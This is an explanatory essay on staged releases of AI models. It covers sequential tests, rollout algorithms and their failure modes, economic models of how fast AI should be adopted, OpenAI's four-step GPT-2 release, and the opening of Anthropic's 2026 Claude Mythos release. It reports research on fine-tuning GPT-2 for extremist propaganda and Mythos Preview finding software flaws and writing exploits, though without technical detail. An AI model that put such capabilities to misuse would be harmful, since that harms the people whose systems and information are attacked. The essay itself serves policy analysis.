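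A sequential test limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. One way to build one is to imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and makes fair bets that something is wrong. If nothing is wrong, the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/α is at most α, a result called Ville's inequality. A developer who raises the alarm when the money reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however often they check the data.

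Suppose 1% of sessions normally crash, and the gambler bets that the rate is now 2%. Each crash doubles the money, and each session without a crash multiplies it by 0.98/0.99. Five crashes in 30 sessions bring it to about 25 times the starting amount, which is enough for an alarm. Zhou and colleagues use tests of this kind to audit AI models, and sometimes reach a conclusion after as few as 20 observations.

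Zhao and colleagues had already used a related test at Uber. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) extends such tests to harm that takes time to appear. It applies its test to memory leaks, faults that slowly use up a device's memory until a program crashes. Some devices crash within minutes and others after hours. In data from a real release, with half the devices on the new version, the test detected extra crashes almost immediately.

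Lindon and Kallus warn against treating an early result as final. In one of their simulations, the new version produces smaller rewards sooner, so it leads at first but ends up behind. When conditions change over time, their method reliably describes what has happened so far but does not predict which version will be better later.

*Always-On Experimentation* (Sandoval, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets new treatments enter a running experiment and old ones leave it. This could suit a developer who changes a model's safeguards during a release, but the method assumes that people who arrive at different times come from the same population.

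### Harm that grows or spreads

Li and colleagues' algorithm failed to control risk in the fifth kind of update, whose effect worsened by 1 per user at each stage. The algorithm predicts the next stage's effect from the average of past stages, so its predictions always lag behind the worsening effect.

Suppose an update has no effect in the first stage, then causes a loss of 1 per user in the second and 2 per user in the third. With the earlier settings and every result equal to its average, the algorithm gives the update to 13 users, then 206, then 101. It predicts a loss of about 95 in the third stage, but the actual loss is 202. That leaves 92 of the budget instead of the predicted 199, so ordinary bad luck can now push the total loss past the limit.

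A sudden change is worse. After a gain of 1 per user in the first stage, the algorithm gives the update to 250 people and estimates about a 0.05% chance of exceeding the loss budget. If the update then causes a loss of 3 per user, the release loses 750 in a single stage.

The guarantee holds if the average effect stays about the same or improves from one stage to the next. Misuse of an AI model could easily get worse, because people need time to find harmful uses and ways around safeguards, and they can share what they find. Later tranches may also contain more people who want to do harm. Little harm in the first stage would then lead the algorithm to widen access just as the danger was growing. A developer could allow for this by assuming that each stage will be worse than the last, but would have to use judgement to decide how much worse, because the earlier stages contain no evidence about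 it.

Harm that is rare but very large causes a similar problem. If one user in 10,000 does damage worth 100,000, the average loss is 10 per user, but a group of 250 would show no damage about 97.5% of the time. The algorithm would then underestimate both the average and the variance of the loss.

Li and colleagues also assume that one user's outcome does not depend on who else has the update. This is reasonable for an app that crashes on its owner's phone, but misuse of AI often hurts other people. Suppose 10 of 500 people get a new model, and one of them uses it for a fraud that causes a loss of 0.2 to each of the 500. The total loss is 100, but the average loss is 0.2 both for people with access and for people without it. Comparing the two groups therefore shows no effect, and the algorithm widens the release without counting any of the loss against its budget.

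Lindon and Kallus make the same assumption, so better sequential tests do not solve this problem. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that there has been little formal study of gradual release for machine-learning models whose data change over time. Comparing whole communities instead of individuals would partly solve the problem. Google already lets developers begin a rollout in selected countries. Comparing countries with and without access could reveal fraud against users' neighbours, but it would miss attacks across borders.

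## Two economic models of AI adoption that disagree about waiting

Li and colleagues' rollout algorithm limits losses but does not count the benefit of reaching users sooner. Economists who study how quickly a society should adopt AI weigh both. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) conclude that adoption should be slow. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) concludes that it should often be fast.

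The two models disagree mainly about where evidence of harm comes from. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, it arrives over time regardless of how many people use the technology. Gans calls this lab learning. Gans's own model uses learning by doing, where evidence comes only from real use and more use produces more of it. In both models, a planner chooses for a whole society, so "adoption" corresponds to access in a staged release.

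### Waiting while time brings evidence

Acemoglu and Lensman imagine an economy with many sectors, each using either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. With probability μ, the new technology will eventually cause a disaster, meaning that it will turn out to have harmful uses, such as disinformation or cyberattacks, whose damage is at least as large as the value of what it produces. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a constant rate λ. Each sector using the new technology at that moment has a probability η of being unable to switch back, and then suffers the damage permanently.

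In their numerical example, μ starts at 20%. They chose twice the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts because they also want to cover lesser harms. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, μ falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

Let Q_O and Q_N be a sector's current output with the old and new technology, g_O and g_N their growth rates, and ρ the rate at which the planner discounts the future. Let d_i be the damage in sector i as a multiple of its output with the new technology. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, sector i should adopt it when

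Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [ Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (d_i − 1) × Q_N/(ρ − g_N) ].

The left side is the gain from using the new technology now. On the right, μλη is the risk per unit of time that a disaster strikes and the sector can't switch back. The bracket is the loss if that happens, which is the old technology's output plus the damage in excess of the new technology's output, both summed over the whole future. As time passes without a disaster, μ falls and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows. Sectors therefore adopt it one after another, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage.

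In the example, damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, η is one half, ρ is 4% and the old technology grows by 2% a year. The formula gives these dates if no disaster occurs:

| Growth of the new technology | First sectors adopt | Half have adopted | All have adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | Year 18 | Year 35 | Year 43 |
| 3.8% a year | Year 9 | Year 48 | Year 59 |

Adoption of the faster technology starts earlier but falls behind that of the slower one from about year 22. For example, in a sector whose damage would be three times its output, the slower technology produces 23% more than the old one in year 35. Getting stuck with it after a disaster would cause a loss of about 226 times the old technology's yearly output, and the risk of that is about 0.1% a year. The expected loss roughly equals the gain, so the sector adopts. With the faster technology, the gain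 would be 88%, nearly four times as large, but the loss would be more than eight times as large because the damage grows with the technology and lasts forever. The sector should therefore wait another 13 years before adopting the faster technology.

This result depends heavily on the discount rate, which is only 0.2 percentage points above the faster technology's growth rate. The formula divides future damage by that difference. If the discount rate is 5% instead of 4% and nothing else changes, faster growth brings full adoption forward, with all sectors adopting the faster technology by year 32 and the slower one by year 36.

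The wait is also long because the new technology in the example starts out no better than the old one, so at first nobody would have a reason to adopt it even if it were safe. If the slower-growing version began 50% better, 12% of sectors would adopt it at once and all of them by year 29. The 40 to 60 years that Acemoglu and Lensman report are therefore not an estimate for AI systems that are already useful.

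Their *Online Appendix* (2024) shows how much the results depend on the assumption that damage grows with capability. If damage is fixed, adoption is much quicker overall, and faster growth speeds it up. Faster growth also speeds up adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that the dangers of AI mostly grow with capability, since a better language model can write better disinformation. That seems right for misuse, but less so for harms such as a one-off loss of private data.

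### Learning only through use

Gans's model has two periods. In the first, the planner lets a share x of society adopt AI. In each period, full adoption brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. Partial adoption scales both down in proportion. AI is harmful with probability μ, and the second period counts δ times as much as the first.

If AI is harmful, the planner finds out before the second period with probability x, the same as the share of adoption. If nothing turns up, the probability of harm falls to

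μ(1 − x) / (1 − μx).

With μ at 0.3, an uneventful period of half adoption brings it down to about 0.18.

With b = 1, d = 3, δ = 0.9 and μ = 0.3, full adoption is worth 1 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.1 per period on average. The best commitment is therefore full adoption in both periods, which is worth 0.19.

Now suppose the planner can respond to what happens, and can reverse adoption completely. If harm shows, nobody uses AI in the second period. If none shows, everyone does. The expected value is

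V(x) = x(b − μd) + δ[ (1 − μ)b − μ(1 − x)(d − b) ].

The first term covers the first period. The bracket contains the benefit if AI is harmless and the net loss if it is harmful but the planner has not found out. With these numbers, V(x) is 0.09 + 0.64x, so the best first step is full adoption, with a value of 0.73, which is 3.8 times the value of the best commitment.

A planner who expects AI to do more harm than good may also want full adoption at first, because a bad first period could lead to a much better decision about the second. In the example, full adoption at first is worthwhile as long as μ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), or 0.49, although a single period of adoption has a negative expected value once μ exceeds 1/3. The January 2024 draft of Gans's paper has a minus sign in the denominator, which would put the limit at 0.90.

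### When adoption can't be reversed

If adoption is irreversible, the share x keeps using AI in the second period even after the planner discovers harm. This happens with probability μx and costs x(d − b), so the value becomes

V(x) = x(b − μd) + δ[ (1 − μ)b − μ(1 − x)(d − b) − μx²(d − b) ].

Collecting terms gives

V(x) = (x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b) × x(1 − x).

The last part is the benefit of learning. If a share x of people get access first, a harmful technology is revealed as harmful with probability x, and the planner can then protect the remaining share, 1 − x. The product x(1 − x) is largest at one half, because a very small first step is unlikely to reveal the harm and a very large one leaves few people to protect.

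Setting the derivative to zero gives

(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)(1 − 2x) = 0,

and hence

x = 1/2 + (b − μd) / (2δμ(d − b)).

In the example, the best first step is 0.5 + 0.1/1.08, or about 0.59. It is worth 0.28, which is 1.47 times the value of the best commitment. The draft gives a different formula, which leads to a first step of 0.77 worth 0.26, so that formula doesn't maximise the draft's objective.

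The formula applies only when its answer lies between 0 and 1 and is better than no adoption. If μ is below about 0.21, the planner should go straight to full adoption, even though it is irreversible. As μ rises above that, the best first step shrinks, but it is still 41% of society at μ = 0.375. Beyond that point, the planner should not start at all. The draft's limit of 0.42 is too high because it leaves out the comparison with no adoption.

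At μ = 0.35, full adoption in both periods would lose 0.095 on average, so the best commitment is to adopt nothing, which is worth 0. A first step of 46% is worth 0.09, a modest gain. As in the two-tranche example, the ratio of the two values is undefined because it would divide by zero.

### The same numbers with lab learning

Under lab learning, if the technology is harmful, tests reveal this before the second period with probability q, regardless of how many people have adopted it. If adoption is reversible, the planner can therefore consider the first period alone and choose full adoption if b is greater than μd and no adoption otherwise.

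If it is irreversible, each further unit of first-period adoption changes the expected value by

(b − μd) − δμq(d − b).

The first part is the immediate gain, and the second is the expected cost of being stuck with a technology that the tests show to be harmful. With μ = 0.3 this equals 0.1 − 0.54q, which is negative if q is above about 0.19, so the planner should then hold everything back until the test results are in. This plan is impossible under learning by doing, because without users there would be no results.

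The table sets q at one half and compares a mildly optimistic planner with a mildly pessimistic one.

| Situation | First step, μ = 0.3 | Value | First step, μ = 0.35 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best commitment | Everyone | 0.19 | Nobody | 0 |
| Learning by doing, reversible | Everyone | 0.73 | Everyone | 0.54 |
| Learning by doing, irreversible | 59% | 0.28 | 46% | 0.09 |
| Lab learning, reversible | Everyone | 0.46 | Nobody | 0.27 |
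| Lab learning, irreversible | Nobody | 0.36 | Nobody | 0.27 |

An optimistic planner who can learn from lab research waits if adoption is irreversible, which is a simple version of Acemoglu and Lensman's result. A pessimistic planner who can learn only through use starts adopting, as Gans finds. When adoption is irreversible and evidence comes from use, the two planners' choices move closer together, because the optimist holds some people back and the pessimist lets some in.

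The table changes two things at once. To isolate the effect of how evidence arrives, suppose half of all adoption proves irreversible after harm is discovered, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, with μ still at 0.3 and q at one half. The best plan is then full adoption at once under learning by doing, worth 0.46, but waiting under lab learning, worth 0.36. Two planners who agree about the benefits, the dangers and the chance of getting stuck can therefore give opposite advice purely because they disagree about how evidence arrives.

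### Adapting is not the same as holding back

A planner adapts by changing the plan in response to evidence, and holds back by giving access to fewer people than could have it now. The two are easy to confuse because staged releases usually involve both. Gans's example separates them. Suppose μ is 0.3 and the planner starts with either half of society or everyone.

| First step | Ignore the evidence | Respond, adoption reversible | Respond, adoption irreversible |
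|---|---|---|---|
| Half, then everyone unless harm stops it | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Everyone at once | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.19 |

In the first column, the planner goes ahead whatever happens, so holding back only delays the benefits. In the second, responding to evidence is very valuable, but holding back still lowers the value, because a smaller first step produces less evidence and the planner could have withdrawn access without holding back first. Holding back raises the value only in the last column, where the planner's one possible response to bad news is to protect people who have not yet adopted.

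A large adaptivity gap is therefore a reason to monitor use closely and keep the ability to withdraw access, but it is not in itself a reason to start small. The largest ratio in the example, 3.8 in the reversible case, comes from a plan that gives everyone access on the first day.

Economic Policy, the journal that published Gans's paper, draws a stronger conclusion in its summary, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*. It says there is "no reason to delay" when only real-world use can reveal harm. That holds for reversible adoption. When adoption is irreversible, Gans's analysis still gives a reason for caution, and in the example an optimistic planner would hold back 41% of society.

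### How much a small group can reveal

Gans assumes that adoption by a tenth of society reveals harm with a probability of one tenth. This assumption is why the best first steps are so large, and it is probably the least realistic part of the model. Software companies often find a serious fault after releasing an update to a few per cent of users. Doubling the group then reveals much less than the first few users did.

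Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume these diminishing returns. In their model, a test on m users produces useful information with probability (m/κ)^a, where κ is the number of users needed to make useful information certain and a is less than 1. The planner should still release to everyone if the expected benefit of a release exceeds its expected harm. Otherwise, the planner should usually test on a limited group first, even though the release is reversible. The first few users provide a lot of information for little harm, and each additional user provides less information than the last.

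Suppose we change Gans's example so that a first group of 10% is certain to reveal any harm, and smaller groups have a chance of revealing it in proportion to their size. When adoption is reversible, the optimist still prefers full adoption (worth 0.73) to a 10% test (0.64), but the pessimist now prefers the test (0.58) to full adoption (0.54). When adoption is irreversible, both should start with 10%. This is worth 0.59 to the optimist, more than twice the 0.28 available when the chance of detection rises only in line with adoption.

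Gans's practical advice fits this version better than the original. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), a commentary for a general audience, he expects the consequences of AI to be hard to reverse and recommends small-scale experiments over a pause. But in the two-period example, whenever an irreversible experiment is worthwhile, the best one covers at least two fifths of society. The case for small experiments therefore depends on the further assumption that small groups reveal a lot.

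That assumption is reasonable for common faults but much weaker for rare misuse or harm that comes to light slowly. Suppose that only a fraction s of the warnings arrive before the second decision in Gans's original model with irreversible adoption. The optimist's best first step is then 0.5 + 0.093/s, which grows as evidence gets worse and reaches full adoption when s is about 0.19. The pessimist's best first step shrinks as evidence gets worse and is zero when s is below about 0.43. A partial first step is worth taking only for the evidence it produces, so when that evidence is poor, planners should act on what they already believe.

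### What time can teach and what only use can

Acemoglu and Lensman call their assumption about evidence a simplification, but defend it by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology before it spreads widely. They accept that early adoption may teach society about misuse or safe use, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors, and they leave this for later work. But they point out that early adoption may itself raise the risk, which Gans's model leaves out.

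Gans replies that laboratory tests, which regulators rely on for medicines and building materials, work when a product behaves the same way outside the laboratory. But they miss how people change their behaviour in response to a technology. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial and still have broad effects once everyone uses it.

Both papers use schools as an example. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools may be unable to give up language models even after it is clear that these tools harm learning. Gans notes that AI may demotivate students by making assessment harder but may also give them new ways to learn, and that only longer use would show the net effect. If both are right, AI in schools combines learning by doing with irreversible adoption, and neither paper's main conclusion applies. The model supports a partial first step in that case, such as adopting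 AI in only some schools or subjects.

Evidence may also require both use and time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning in one model and allows for side effects that become visible only after a technology has been in use long enough. A week of wide use would not reveal such a side effect, and neither would ten years of laboratory work. Developers who expect this kind of harm gain little from a large first group unless they also wait long enough afterwards.

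Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that the speed of learning never changes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers when a developer should pause AI development to do safety research. If research is equally productive at every stage and its results stay useful, the pause should come early. A later pause can be better only if stronger models make the research more productive and early results would have gone out of date. Even then, waiting may not be better, because the developer runs more risk before the pause.

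### When the developer decides

So far the planner has borne all the damage, but a company that releases an AI system bears only part of it. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, a firm's technology does damage worth four times the firm's output, and the firm bears half of that damage. With the earlier numbers, all sectors would then adopt the slower-growing technology by year 31 instead of 43, and the faster-growing one by year 40 instead of 59.

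Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, so the sector that should wait longest might go first. A uniform tax on AI use delays everyone but can't change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider a rule that lets sectors with low potential damage adopt freely and bars the others until a set date. For a staged release, this suggests opening the least dangerous uses first. With learning by doing, however, harmless uses may reveal little about dangerous ones, a drawback of this order that their model doesn't include.

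Gans prefers to make developers pay for harm after it occurs. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024) models a society that learns about harm only through use. In this model, liability does better than advance restrictions in many cases because it allows use to reveal harm while giving firms a reason to consider that possibility.

Guerreiro and colleagues object that liability fails when developers are more optimistic than society. To illustrate with Gans's example, suppose adoption is irreversible and a developer must pay for all damage but believes that μ is 0.2, while the regulator believes it is 0.35. The developer releases to everyone at once. The regulator estimates that this loses 0.095, whereas a first step of 46% would gain 0.09. Liability is weaker still if the damage could exceed what the company can pay.

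In their solution, the regulator first decides whether to allow a full release or only a test with a limited number of users, then uses the test results to approve or withdraw the system. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because the limit applies to everyone. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as an example of such a test. Anthropic chose the restriction itself, which also fits their model, since a developer that bears some of the harm may want to test. But such a developer would usually choose a larger test group than is best for society.

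They treat irreversible release more crudely, by giving the second period no weight. A test then has no value, and the regulator should allow releases whose expected benefit exceeds their expected harm. This leaves out the option of starting with a few users and adding more later, which is the only thing that makes release worthwhile for the pessimist in Gans's example.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) addresses a different problem, which is that the regulator may not know how the developer learns. Without a hard cap, each month that passes without a disaster can make the developer just confident enough to continue. Society would have stopped on the same evidence because it bears more of the harm. If the regulator uses some taxes instead of a cap, worst-case losses are unbounded. A hard cap prevents this, and the regulator can raise it as its own confidence grows.

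Their 2026 model extends the cap to learning through both use and time. The regulator sets a maximum level of deployment for each date and adjusts it to the evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this gives the best guaranteed result across all the ways the developer might privately learn more than the regulator. A developer that deploys more slowly than the cap allows does society no harm, because it preserves the option to stop.

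This makes the developer's way of learning less important, but the regulator's still matters. To set the cap, the regulator has to work out the best path given the evidence it will itself see, so it must still judge how much of that evidence will come from use and how much from time. The model also assumes that deployment can never be reversed, so it does not cover a developer that can open an AI system to everyone and later withdraw it. Gans finds the least reason to hold back in that case.

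## GPT-2 in 2019: four model sizes over nine months

Staged release of language models began with GPT-2, which OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. The model was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, and it could continue a prompt for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI published the weights for anyone to download, which made adoption irreversible. In Gans's model, a partial first step can be the better choice when adoption is irreversible.

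OpenAI released GPT-2 in four versions of increasing size, measured by the number of parameters, or weights. Each version was stronger than the last and open to everyone, so the release was staged by model size rather than by groups of users. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI and its partners learned between the steps.

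| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full size | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample texts from all four sizes, simple detector |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% | First version of the report, template for sharing agreements |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Stronger detector, updated report |

### The reasons at each step

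In February 2019, OpenAI released only the smallest version of GPT-2, so that researchers could experiment with it. It withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, or produce spam and abuse in bulk, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). OpenAI knew that some outsiders could reproduce the full model, but hoped to give the field time to discuss the implications. It called the decision an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and promised to return to the subject in six months. It gave no timetable for releasing the larger versions.

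OpenAI first described its approach as "staged release" in May. It judged the 355-million-parameter model riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the full model, and it believed that many others could already train a model similar to the 355-million one. It also considered how easily people could generate coherent text with each model, how much demand there was for good uses, and what experts inferred about uses that nobody could observe.

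By August, OpenAI had found little misuse and a range of useful applications, including tools that complete code and correct grammar. It released the half-size version and planned to publish the largest "in a few months", but said that findings from a partner or malicious use of the new version could plausibly change that plan.

Other developers had released larger language models by November, but OpenAI kept to what it called its original plan in order to provide "a test case of a full staged release process".

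### How convincing the text was

Before publishing the larger versions, OpenAI shared them with four research partners: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. Under the standard agreement, partners could use the model only for approved research. They had to report every four weeks and submit papers for a safety review 30 days before sending them to a publisher. The agreement expired at the end of the evaluation, so OpenAI could end the partners' access, which it could not do for the public once the weights were published.

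At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether readers found GPT-2's news stories credible. In their early work, they gave the model the opening of a real New York Times article and picked the most readable of its continuations. In one group of readers, 72% found the generated articles credible, compared with 83% for real ones.

Kreps and McCain's follow-up removed the human selection of stories, because a spammer would want to automate the process. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all from the first sentence of one article about a North Korean cargo ship. About 200 people per version, recruited online, each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

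| Version | Average credibility | Gain over the previous size |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 | |
| 774 million | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 | 0.19 (not statistically significant) |

The small final gain made OpenAI "more inclined" to release the full model, but that gain was measured against the 774-million-parameter model, which OpenAI had already released. If OpenAI had held that model back, the relevant gain would have been 0.84, from 6.07 to 6.91, which was significant. When harm has diminishing returns, each irrevocable release makes the next one look safer, because much of the damage is already possible. A developer could therefore end up releasing its strongest model through steps that each seem minor.

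The study also provides only narrow evidence about disinformation. Every story came from the same opening sentence, and Kreps and McCain tested the versions one after another instead of assigning readers to them at random. They measured belief in a single story, not the effect of thousands of posts.

### Extremist text and automatic detection

The Middlebury team fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist. They generated about 50 texts with each model and compared the texts' characteristic words and topics. The texts mostly matched the ideology of the writing used for training, so a group with some technical skill could have used GPT-2 to produce propaganda.

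This made detection more important. OpenAI's simple detector, which looked only at how often words and pairs of words occurred, recognised text from the smallest version with 88% accuracy and text from the largest with 74%, where guessing would have achieved 50%. When GPT-2 chose each word from only the 40 most likely candidates, the figures rose to 97% and 93%. A stronger detector, built by fine-tuning another language model called RoBERTa, reached about 95% on the largest version in a test with 5,000 human texts and 5,000 from GPT-2.

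If one online post in a hundred came from GPT-2 and a detector correctly classified 95% of both human and GPT-2 posts, about five out of every six posts it flagged would still be written by humans. OpenAI estimated in August that a detector in real use would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

The Middlebury team found a more promising use for imperfect detectors. They tried GROVER, a model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI that could both generate and detect synthetic text. In a small sample, it missed most of the texts from fine-tuned models but almost never flagged human writing as synthetic, so an investigator would have reason to suspect an account even if GROVER flagged only 1 or 2% of its posts.

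Results from small models didn't transfer reliably to large ones. Solaiman and colleagues found that a detector trained on text from a larger GPT-2 also worked well on text from a smaller one, but a detector trained on the smaller model's text was less reliable on the larger model's. A defender who had worked only with the small model released in February would have been poorly prepared for the largest one, released in November. The sample texts that OpenAI published in May partly solved this problem by letting outsiders study the largest model's writing before anyone could download the model.

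### Looking for misuse

OpenAI also watched public websites and forums where people had previously organised disinformation and harassment. It found people discussing misuse, but no clear evidence that they were sharing malicious code and no large-scale misuse. The people involved seemed to have little technical knowledge, and the discussion had died down by the May release. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the discussion to the media attention that followed the announcement.

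This was reasonable evidence about amateurs, who tend to talk in public. It was much weaker evidence about criminal groups and governments, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge. They knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models, and said OpenAI could not devote significant resources to fighting such actors.

As an invented example, suppose OpenAI initially estimated a 20% chance that amateurs would misuse the model and the same chance that skilled groups would. If it would notice misuse by amateurs 80% of the time, seeing none lowers the estimate for amateurs to about 5%. If it would notice misuse by skilled groups only 10% of the time, seeing none lowers the estimate for skilled groups only to about 18%.

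Releasing models by size helped with monitoring because spammers could download the first version as easily as researchers could, so the early users resembled the later ones. But a spring with little misuse of the smallest version was weak evidence about the largest, because OpenAI itself expected misuse to become more likely as text generators became more reliable. In OpenAI's 2026 releases to approved customers and alpha testers, by contrast, the early users are unusual, but they use the model that others will get.

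### Other people's copies

Waiting protects the public only if nobody else releases the same thing. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some of them were cautious too. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish a copy but decided against it after talking to researchers. AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator, which it described as equal in size to the public versions of GPT-2 and GROVER. OpenAI's restraint therefore influenced at least some other developers for a time, and each larger release may have raised the model size they considered acceptable to release.

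Later in August, two master's students at Brown University released their own 1.5-billion-parameter version. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing. The students, who had no earlier experience with language models, adapted GROVER's code. Their copy performed about as well as the original on most of the standard text collections they tested. They argued that withholding the model offered little security because so many others could do the same, and that large models were the best tools for detecting synthetic text.

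From then until November, anyone could download a model of this strength, which reduced the value of waiting. In the two-tranche example from the start, being able to stop the second tranche was worth up to 0.6. If a share r of that tranche's benefits and harms will happen anyway through someone else's copy, stopping is worth at most 0.6 × (1 − r), or 0.06 when r is 0.9. The last ten weeks of OpenAI's wait could still produce research, but they could prevent very little misuse.

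### Whether evidence changed the schedule

OpenAI's published record doesn't show that any observation delayed, advanced or cancelled a release. The closest case is the decision in May. In February, OpenAI had announced no plan to publish the larger versions, and it later said that other groups' progress towards replication had "informed" what it released. That progress probably affected the May decision, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell what the company would have done without it.

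Several findings could have been reasons to stop. The Middlebury team showed that extremists could adapt the model, and OpenAI considered its best detector too inaccurate to use alone. In August, OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version and said in the same announcement that it had become more cautious about releasing language models because of research on how convincing the text was. OpenAI never published a threshold, such as a credibility score or a level of misuse, that would have kept the next version private.

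The release schedule fits two explanations equally well. OpenAI may have followed an adaptive policy and seen nothing bad enough to make it stop, or it may have been committed to publishing all four models by the end of the year. Its stated wish to complete a full test case favours the second explanation for the final release.

Much of the useful evidence also didn't depend on publishing the smaller versions. Cornell studied the full model under contract, and OpenAI tested its detectors in-house. In the economic models' terms, this was mostly lab learning. The public releases added evidence about everyday applications and forum discussions.

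### Critics then and now

Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that many academic researchers in 2019 thought OpenAI had exaggerated GPT-2's danger. Some suspected a publicity stunt because OpenAI had demonstrated the model to selected journalists but refused to release it. One AI publication wrote an open letter urging OpenAI to release the model. OpenAI argued at the time that the field would eventually need norms for dangerous models and should practise before the stakes were higher.

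OpenAI has since come closer to its critics' view of the release. *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the company's treatment of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power, and links it to an old belief that human-level AI would arrive in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who worked on the release and later left OpenAI, rejected this account on X. He wrote that none of the caution depended on such a belief, and that releasing GPT-2 in steps and sharing the lessons was an early form of OpenAI's current approach. He worries that the new account puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to delay a release.

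Jack Clark, another co-author of the 2019 report, has been more self-critical. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes a passage in which he still expects well-founded forecasts of harm to come true eventually. But he thinks people have a poor record of predicting when the harm will come and how large it will be, which makes such forecasts a weak basis for present policy.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz draws a different lesson in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, arguing that if capabilities grow exponentially, developers who respond only to effects they can already observe will respond too late. Both arguments can be right. The critics' case is strongest on the delay itself, because students with $50,000 could end it. The lack of visible misuse is weaker support for their case, because OpenAI couldn't see the most capable potential misusers.

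### Release as a gradient

Irene Solaiman, lead author of the 2019 report, later placed GPT-2 on a six-level scale from fully closed to fully open in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The two middle levels are access hosted on the developer's servers and access through a programming interface (API). Greater openness makes outside audits and research easier but misuse harder to control.

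Staged release differs from the other five levels of access because it is a move between them over time. Each version of GPT-2 went from closed or shared with partners to downloadable, skipping the two middle levels, where a developer can still monitor users and withdraw access. Solaiman defines a staged release as one that takes place over a "predetermined amount of time". If the developer also fixes the steps in advance, the release is a commitment.

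Staged release through intermediate levels of access can also fail. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and intended to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days. Solaiman notes that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

Solaiman's survey of releases from 2018 to 2022 shows that developers restricted language models more often after GPT-2. This doesn't prove that developers were following GPT-2's example, because models also became larger in those years and more of them came from big companies. OpenAI released GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, through an API, where it could observe how people used the model. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the misuse the company found often differed from what it had feared most.

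## Claude Mythos: from about fifty organisations to two hundred and beyond

OpenAI published GPT-2's weights, so it could not take back any step of that release. Anthropic offers its Claude Mythos models only through its own services and those of its cloud partners, so it can withdraw access. In June 2026 it withdrew two models within days of releasing them. Anthropic staged the Mythos release mainly by user group, whereas OpenAI staged GPT-2 by model size.

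| Date in 2026 | Step | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Expansion | About 150 more |
| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Everyone (Fable 5), a few trusted partners (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | Withdrawal of both | Nobody |
| 26 June | Partial return of Mythos 5 | Over 100 US companies and agencies |
| 1 July | Return of Fable 5 | Everyone |
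| 21 August | Mythos 5 inside a scanning tool | Business customers, who see only the results |
| 6 October | Three levels of verified access | Security professionals who qualify |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Everyone (Fable 5.2), verified organisations (Mythos 5.2) |
| 30 November | Pause announced | No general release of new frontier models |

### The first fifty and the condition for going further

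Before it gave anyone access, Anthropic knew that Mythos Preview could be dangerous if misused. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks of testing, the model found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also wrote many exploits (programs that use a flaw to break into a system) without human help.

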